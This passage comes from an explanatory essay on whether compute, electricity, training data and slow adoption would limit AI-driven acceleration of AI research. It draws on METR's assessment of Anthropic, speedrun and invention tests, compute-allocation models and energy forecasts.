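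The agents made their mistakes in testing hypotheses and drawing conclusions. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, and when they failed on small tests, it concluded that no such useful signal existed. One of the human authors called this "a huge leap". Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake when it abandoned SDPO, a method known to work, after a few bad results. In both cases the agent had a reasonable idea and could run the experiments, but it misjudged how much a failed experiment proved.

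More AI labour would probably not have helped. Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent, even after Kirgis and colleagues gave them an extra day. Automated reviewers, some of them AI models that saw only the finished paper, also pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. But these reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

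So AI may already be better at judging research than at doing it. If it is, a company could use those judgments to train AI to do better research, and the bottleneck might soon ease. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI is the better judge, because both papers were bad. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

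Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that AI had written the work. But bias is unlikely to explain such low scores. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. Repeating one project with Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

Newer models show some of the same weaknesses in ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded tests, run in November, of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing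 ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using them as judges.

### Research that is cheap to check

AI does much better when a computer can check the answer. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers software can verify, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can check every step without judging whether the approach was promising.

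Some AI research can be checked almost as easily. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a set quality with as little training as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 attempts by 18 models, working alone, at the version of the contest about optimisers. Optimisers are the rules for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Lower scores are better; the starting code scored 3,290 and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after 811 experiments over nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record.

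The same two models took part in Epoch AI's invention test, with very different results.

| Model | Speedrun: share of the gap to the human record | Invention test: share of the human method's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 82% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 15% |

The two columns measure different things, and the speedrun is a public contest, so the models may have learned some of its tricks in training. Both tests had a numerical score, so a score alone isn't enough to make research easy for AI. It also helps if each trial is quick and luck has little effect on the result. Fable 5 could run about 93 speedrun experiments a day, and a bad idea wasted only a few minutes.

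Progress on such tasks has been quick. After 24 hours on the speedrun, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of the gap, and Sol had closed 19%. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, partly because of its performance on another version of the speedrun. METR still thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research.

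### Judgement and checking as bottlenecks

A quick and reliable check can make up for poor judgement. Suppose one in a hundred of an agent's ideas is useful. If it tries 500 and a computer can recognise the useful ones, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. But if the check also passes 5% of the useless ideas, about 30 of the 500 will pass, and someone has to work out which five or so are useful. People still do much of this work. According to the *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, but people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

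In AI research, checking ideas also uses chips, especially when an idea needs a test near full scale. A million automated researchers with poor judgement would make the shortage of research compute worse, because they would produce far more ideas than anyone could test. With excellent judgement, they could choose the few experiments worth running. Forethought's reply to the compute objection assumes AI researchers will do this, but the agents in these experiments didn't do it well.

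How much this limits progress depends on how much of AI research is like the speedrun. Companies judge many improvements by measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text or how long a program takes to run, and AI could make large gains on those targets without good judgement about which questions to research. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from this kind of work. AI's judgement may also improve as fast as its coding did. Similar weaknesses appeared in Opus 4.8 in the summer and in newer models in November, but a few months is too short a time to show that the limit will last.

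Even large gains on a task may speed up research only modestly. By Amdahl's law, if work like METR's fixed task takes up a third of a project, doing it 1.8 times as fast makes the whole project only about 17% faster. These tests also mostly measure one model or a small group of agents on one task, whereas a leading company could run many thousands of copies that share results.

The experiments don't provide an estimate of σ either, because none of them varied research compute and labour separately inside a leading company. Fable 5's share of the speedrun gap rose from 41% after one day to 82% after nearly nine, but it also did more thinking and ran more experiments over that time, so we can't tell which it needed more. The randomised compute budgets that Cunningham and colleagues propose would separate the two effects.

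## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

Only AI companies hold the records that would show whether their research has sped up, and outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine some of its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

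### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR's list of the data it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measures of pretraining (a model's initial training, mostly on text) and of reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

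The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, much like Ho and colleagues' scale. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
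| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. We therefore can't tell from the index alone whether Anthropic's progress had barely accelerated or nearly tripled in speed. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish, and its team was not unanimous.

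METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the index did understate the earlier models, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If its normal pace was 10 points a year but fell to 8 during that stretch, a later pace of 16 would look like a doubling when it was 1.6 times normal.

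Based on newer unreleased models, METR considered a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. A lasting change matters for the argument about an intelligence explosion, although a pace that doubles and then stays constant isn't strictly an explosion. The index also mostly covers well-specified tasks, which AI already does best, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

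### AI's contribution and the missing analysis of bottlenecks

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it as of October 2026, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

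AI contributed mostly by helping people. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

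According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further in the coming twelve months. Of everything in the assessment, this bears most directly on whether bottlenecks would slow an intelligence explosion, but it is also one of the hardest to check, because details of bottlenecks and forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, and some key intermediate measures were redacted. Readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any of them was. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since a list of what limits a leading company's research would be useful to its competitors, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

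### Research compute that grows with AI help

Research compute could still explain some of the acceleration even if training compute is ruled out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If so, some of the 80% that METR attributes to AI came from the extra chips.

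Tadepalli illustrates this with a formula from Greenblatt, who raised the abacus objection to the CES function:

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress here means the pace of algorithmic improvement, and each quantity is a multiple of its earlier level. The formula is the Cobb–Douglas case, in which σ is 1. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour (2^(1/0.55)) if research compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles, because the exponents add up to 1.

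If AI lets each researcher test more ideas, chips for experiments become more valuable. A company that can get more chips at a constant price will then add research compute until it has grown by the same factor as labour. Suppose the pace of research has doubled and AI caused 80% of the gain, measured in doublings. AI then made research 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. If labour and research compute each grew 1.74-fold, the extra labour contributed a factor of 1.74^0.55, or 1.36, and the extra compute contributed 1.74^0.45, or 1.28. Other causes contributed the remaining factor of 1.15. The extra labour from AI therefore accounts for 55% of 80%, or 44%, of the acceleration, while research compute accounts for 36% and other causes for 20%.

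Growth in research compute here means growth beyond the old trend, because Anthropic was presumably adding compute before October 2025 too. Without that extra compute, AI would have had to make researchers about 2.7 times as productive to produce the same gain.

AI's share would be higher if extra research compute were hard to get. Anthropic has to buy chips or divert them from training and customers, so each addition may cost more than the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubles. If the cost rose that steeply, Greenblatt's formula implies that research compute would grow by only about 0.3% for each 1% rise in labour. Slow decisions could have the same effect if, after a full year, Anthropic had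 made less than a third of the best adjustment. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading companies did not pay close attention to how they divide their compute.

Even under these assumptions, AI's share falls short of METR's 80%. The formula attributes 80% of the combined gain from labour and compute to AI. If other causes account for a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the total is about 64%. It would be 80% only if research compute had stayed on its old trend.

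A larger exponent for labour would also raise AI's share. The table repeats the calculation with different exponents.

| Labour's exponent | Labour needed to double the pace with compute fixed | AI's share if compute grows with labour |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 times | 27% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 40% |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 44% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 times | 72% |

Tadepalli considers an exponent of 0.9 implausible. If spending reflects what each input contributes, Epoch AI's estimates put labour's exponent below 0.55, because companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. The top row uses the one-third salary share that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI's share also stays limited if labour and compute are complements. Barlark puts it below 75% in that case, even if the marginal cost of compute quadruples with every doubling.

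Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, which is the weak point of the argument. The interviews offer some support, since one researcher told METR that they were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. A monthly record of how much compute Anthropic gave to research would be much better evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, which could supply such a record.

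METR and Tadepalli may be describing the same events but attributing the acceleration differently. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had made compute more useful, then 80% is a fair estimate of how much of the acceleration would not have happened without AI. But a software intelligence explosion has to run on a fixed stock of chips. In the example above, the same AI help without the extra compute would have made research 1.36 times as fast instead of 1.74.

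METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, but takes it to mean that Anthropic can get more compute, which is different from not needing more.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Greenblatt's formula is about algorithms, while METR's index measures the capability of finished models, which also depends on training compute. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress must therefore have accelerated more than the index did. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

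Suppose better algorithms and growing training compute each produced half of the earlier progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Under Greenblatt's formula, this requires about 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays on its old trend, or three times as much of both labour and research compute if they grow together.

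Cotra estimates that algorithms improved two to three times as fast, and gives labour and research compute equal weight. This speedup then requires labour to be multiplied by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to keep adding labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold gain.

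The agreement only weakly supports either number. Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute did not grow faster than before, which Tadepalli disputes. If compute grew along with labour, the initial gain in labour could have been as small as two- to threefold. We therefore can't work out from the index alone how productive Anthropic's researchers have become.

### What lines of code can show

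Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implied for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that new code was as good as old code, and that AI did not help with anything else. Under these assumptions, the Cobb–Douglas model gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, for each researcher.

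The 2.8-fold speed-up applies only to labour. Using Greenblatt's formula with compute fixed, Kwa calculated that it would make research as a whole about 1.77 times as fast. So even if every new line of code is as useful as the old ones, an eightfold rise in code would less than double the pace of research.

Kwa also tested whether research work other than coding, such as thinking and discussion, might be a bottleneck. The σ in this table measures how easily coding can replace that work. It is separate from the σ between labour and compute.

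| σ between coding and other work | How much faster an hour of coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up for the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes, because the eightfold rise already reflects how people chose to spend their time. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers move most of their hours to the other work, so they could write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. If the two are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, and a smaller gain per hour is enough for the same eightfold rise.

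If coding and the rest of a researcher's work were perfect complements, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is probably at least 0.5, because he doubts that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it. This is some evidence that the work AI does not speed up limits researchers' output less than Amdahl's law would imply for a fixed list of tasks. But this assumes that researchers choose their tasks to advance their research, and that a line of code represents as much output as it did in 2024.

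Both assumptions are doubtful. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task with it (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 cuts the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then estimates a researcher speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08 times, using a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 to 8 times the old level over two quarters in which AI was already writing most of the code.

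People also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. If half of the remaining 4.4-fold rise were nearly worthless, useful code would have grown 2.2-fold and the simple model would give a speed-up of only about 1.5. Researchers may also spend more time on code because coding has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

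### Why staff reports mislead

Surveys of staff usually produce higher numbers. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that the model Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

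If these gains applied to all research labour and compute was fixed, research would be 2.1 times as fast in March and 3.9 times as fast in October by Greenblatt's formula. Yet Anthropic's April 2026 document on Mythos Preview put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a doubling. Either staff exaggerated their gains, or the gains applied to only part of the work. According to the same document, the acceleration was mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic has also written that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still lags at choosing goals.

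Honest answers can mislead too, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher who used to make one chart a day and now makes ten could truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, even if nine of the charts were not worth making. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Asking about value is better, but it still relies on people to judge their own work, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

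Earlier in the year, METR had criticised a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was unlikely to automate research. METR said that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

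Companies' public summaries can also differ from their internal estimates. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Surveys are not precise enough for estimates this close to a threshold.

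### Binding, bypassed or growing in step

Anthropic seems to have partly overcome the bottleneck of training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, so something else, such as algorithms or training data, must have improved faster than before.

Research compute more likely grew in step with AI help, as Tadepalli's argument predicts. That would explain why METR found no compute shortage ahead while a researcher still named compute as one of the two things holding the work back, since a scarce input seldom stops progress at a company that keeps adding more of it. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45) before any help from AI. Some of that growth only offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If research compute also outgrew training runs,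 Anthropic could run more near-frontier experiments each year, and its researchers had more compute to work with than the sceptics' version of the CES model assumes.

None of these measurements shows limited compute stopping the acceleration, but none comes from a company whose research compute could not grow. They are therefore much better evidence that AI can speed up research while the chip supply grows than that it could do so without new chips.

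## Supply of chips, electricity and training data

A company can add research compute, as Anthropic probably did, only if it can buy more chips and has somewhere to run them. Engineers design a chip, a factory prints the design on silicon, and a packaging plant joins the processor to its memory. The finished chips then need a building connected to the electricity grid.

These steps take anywhere from weeks to years. The table's figures for chips come from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson et al., March 2025), and those for buildings and power lines come from a short news article, *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

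| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Start printing a new chip design | Weeks |
| Print as many AI chips as already exist | About 12 months |
| Build a chip factory | Years |
| Build a data centre | Two to three years |
| Build a high-voltage line or substation | Roughly four to six years |

The 12-month figure is a rough inference from how quickly AI chip revenue was doubling at Nvidia, the leading designer. Of the steps with a definite figure, the grid is the slowest, though building a chip factory might take as long.

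Companies can work on several steps at once, but the chips can't start running until the longest one is finished. Suppose a company starts building a data centre and orders a new substation on the same day. The building might be ready after two and a half years and the substation after five. Even if the building took half as long, the data centre could not open until the substation was ready.

Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes that power grids are the real bottleneck, not AI chips. But data centers also need memory to operate, and that is scarce too. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a shortage of the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. The agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

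### Electricity and the queue for the grid

The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. The agency thinks delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

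The 2030 figure is only about 3% of world electricity demand, but data centres cluster in a few places. O'Sullivan reports that in several major markets, announced data centres would need more power than the local system now supplies at its peak. The IEA used satellites to identify 93 large AI sites under construction, which together will need about 50 gigawatts (GW). That is as much as Great Britain uses at its peak, and about 26 times the capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet at the end of 2025.

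Data centre operators don't use all the capacity they ask for. The IEA expects about 120 GW of new capacity by the end of the decade, but an extra 515 TWh of consumption a year averages only 59 GW. Operators install servers gradually, and IEA analysts say they often request larger grid connections than they need at first, so some of the connection queue is for power that nobody will use for years.

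Better use of existing lines could shorten the wait for a grid connection. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. New grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. A data centre might get a faster connection by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. Regulators would have to approve such arrangements, which could begin before any new lines are built.

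Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by building gas-fired power stations on site. This is difficult because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its servers' rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, or 130 to 170 megawatts for a 100-megawatt site. Batteries can smooth the swings, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* calls them critical for the next generation of sites. Gas turbines are now scarce too, after orders rose 70% in 2025. Developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

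### A fixed stock and a growing one

None of these delays affects chips that are already running. They limit how fast the stock of compute can grow, whereas in models of a software intelligence explosion the stock is fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a very fast explosion, because even a stock that doubles every year grows by only 19% in three months. Over several years, it doesn't match what has happened so far. The IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months.

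In the CES model, the ceiling on research speed rises in proportion to research compute. If the ceiling starts at about 6 times today's pace and research compute doubles every year, the ceiling reaches 11 times after one year and 45 times after three. With 25% annual growth in compute, it takes three years to reach 11 times. Labour and compute are still complements in this example, but compute, the scarce input, becomes less scarce.

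If only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, the ceiling rises less, or not at all, because companies also use the new chips to make those runs bigger. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Runs can't keep growing at that rate if the world's stock of AI chips only doubles each year. If the leading run used 5% of the stock now, the leading run within four years would need all of it, unless runs lasted longer.

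The growth also depends on spending. The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. By October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

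Spending can't rise by 75% a year for long. At that rate it would reach nearly $3.8 trillion in 2029 alone, but Morales reports that the IEA expects about $4 trillion by 2030. If the IEA's figure covers the five years from 2026, it averages $800 billion a year, not much more than those four companies plan to spend this year. The IEA also says data centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for with their own money and now depends on investors' confidence, which makes it less secure than before. The Next Web reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom has already left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they bring in.

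If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. A company that has 100,000 chips and buys 50,000 more each year expands its stock by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. A compute bottleneck that seems mild during an investment boom could therefore become more severe later.

### Three feedback loops

AI might also help increase the supply of compute. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which better AI could lead to even better AI. They roughly estimate how likely each loop is to accelerate by itself and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

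| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of accelerating alone | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and the tools around models | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

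They expect AI to automate the loops in the same order. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip engineers mostly work at other companies, learn much of their craft from senior colleagues, and have to test ideas on physical equipment. Automating chip production would require robots that can do everything from mining to assembling a factory, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

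The slowest feedback loop, in which robots build factories and more robots, is also the one they think most likely to accelerate. If robots could do all of this work, doubling the number of robots would double the rate at which new ones are built, and any improvement in their design would speed up production further. In chip technology, each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For algorithms, the central estimate is only slightly above one doubling. But these are judgements about what would happen without regulation or conflict, and the figure for chips counts all research spending, not just spending on cognitive work.

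AI could shorten the physical delays in several ways. The quickest is to design chips that existing factories can make without new equipment. Improving an EUV machine takes longer, because ASML has to build the machine and a chip maker has to install it. A company could also give its largest training run a bigger share of new chips instead of waiting for the whole stock to double. Later, AI might invent faster ways to build factories, and robots might take over the final assembly of a factory before they could make every machine inside it.

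How much of this happens may depend on how far software alone improves AI first. If it improved AI a millionfold within months, the resulting systems might cut the physical delays sharply, and the other feedback loops would start quickly. If the software loop slowed after a thousandfold gain, further progress would have to wait for factories. Davidson and colleagues think both outcomes are plausible.

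They also argue that physical production could in principle become extremely fast, because the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double in days. This is reasonable evidence that no law of physics requires a factory to take years to build. It is weak evidence about how fast production can grow in the next decade, since extreme ultraviolet lithography took over thirty years to reach products, and a new power line may need permission from everyone whose land it crosses.

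### Loops that reinforce each other

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone may do so together. Suppose that doubling research effort makes algorithms 1.5 times as efficient and chips 1.5 times as powerful. Either gain alone would provide only 1.5 times as much AI labour for twice the effort, so progress would slow. But the gains multiply, because the better algorithms run on the better chips. Together they provide 2.25 times as much labour, enough for progress to accelerate.

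*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues model a technological feedback, in which advances in one field make research in others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the condition more simply: each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

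In a simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. This result seriously challenges arguments based only on a fixed supply of chips, because it shows how a small amount of automation elsewhere can add to the software feedback loop.

The timing is less plausible. The simple version of the condition ignores how long returns take, so a dollar that returns $1.10 meets it whether that takes one year or ten. A new substation can take up to about six years, and if a chip factory takes three, six years allows only two rounds of factory building. An explosion within six years would have to rely mostly on software and on factories and power lines already under way, unless AI also made construction much faster.

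### Training data

More chips would not help much if models ran out of useful things to learn from. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Much of this data is now practice tasks for reinforcement learning rather than text, and people have to design many of these tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes them for leading AI developers, says expertise is the main constraint. For example, he needs specialists in attacks hidden in the text models read to train models to resist them, and there are few to hire.

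Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks a lack of data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI research depends on skills that people learn from experience and seldom write down, such as coordinating dozens of projects or judging which experiments are worth running. Learning more from each example would not help a model if the examples didn't exist. Reed expects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would fail.

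The main reply is that AI can make its own data wherever a computer can check the answer. If a model solves one in ten hard mathematics problems, software can check a million attempts and keep the 100,000 correct solutions to train the next model. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Davidson also expects AI to find ways of learning from far fewer examples, because people already do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more practice.

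By the time they learn to drive, teenagers have spent years learning how objects and people move, so the comparison with them is less encouraging than it looks. Driving also supports the sceptics' case, since self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because they have to practise safely on real roads. A company can't run millions of trials there in an afternoon, as it can with a game. Sceptics add that a model can't generate realistic data about a setting it doesn't yet understand.

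So far, AI has improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It still makes poor decisions in open-ended research, as the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues showed. A shortage of training data therefore seems unlikely to stop companies from automating the checkable parts of AI research, but it could well delay the automation of research judgement, which takes longer to test. Reed's example of TSMC is mainly about chip production, so it's a stronger argument against the physical feedback loops than against a software intelligence explosion.

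Synthetic data also eases the data shortage partly by increasing demand for chips. Transformer reports that, by some guesses, data generation uses about 20% of AI companies' compute. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that generated more data would have less compute left for experiments. Neither side expects synthetic data to replace every slow real-world experiment. Even a very capable AI might have to wait decades, for example, to learn which medicines slow ageing.

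## Use of AI in the wider economy

Even with enough chips, electricity and data, an AI company has little effect on the wider economy until other people use its models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take a long time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts profound but gradual effects, even if AI itself keeps improving quickly. They therefore say that their view shouldn't become more convincing when a new model disappoints or less convincing after a breakthrough.

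### From method to reorganised work

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which AI changes the economy into four steps. First, researchers find a method that gives models a new ability. Companies then build products around it. Next, people learn what the products are good for and change how they work. Finally, organisations change their structure and procedures, which may also require new laws. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but the last step often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the timescale for AI's transformative effects as "over decades".

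They also distinguish access from use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically, which shows how a better product can shorten the learning step.

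Another cause of delay is that AI often speeds up steps that weren't bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software had already made those steps quick, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the rest. They think competition can also cancel out the gains in law and science. For example, a court case doesn't end any sooner if the lawyers on both sides write twice as many documents.

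### Whether AI could do the reorganising

People did the slow work of fitting earlier technologies into organisations. A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that people moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but AI could take over mental work too. It might write the software connecting it to a company's old systems, train the staff and redesign their procedures. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes it a continuation of past technologies.

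This is a good reply to arguments from history, because much of what economists call co-invention is thinking and programming. A bank that replaced its mainframe in 1992 needed scarce programmers to work out what its old programs did. An AI agent might now read them all in a few days. New companies could also build their procedures around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

But faster work can't remove all of the delay. A hospital may need a regulator's approval, its staff's agreement and months of trial use. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits on AI are external in this way, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

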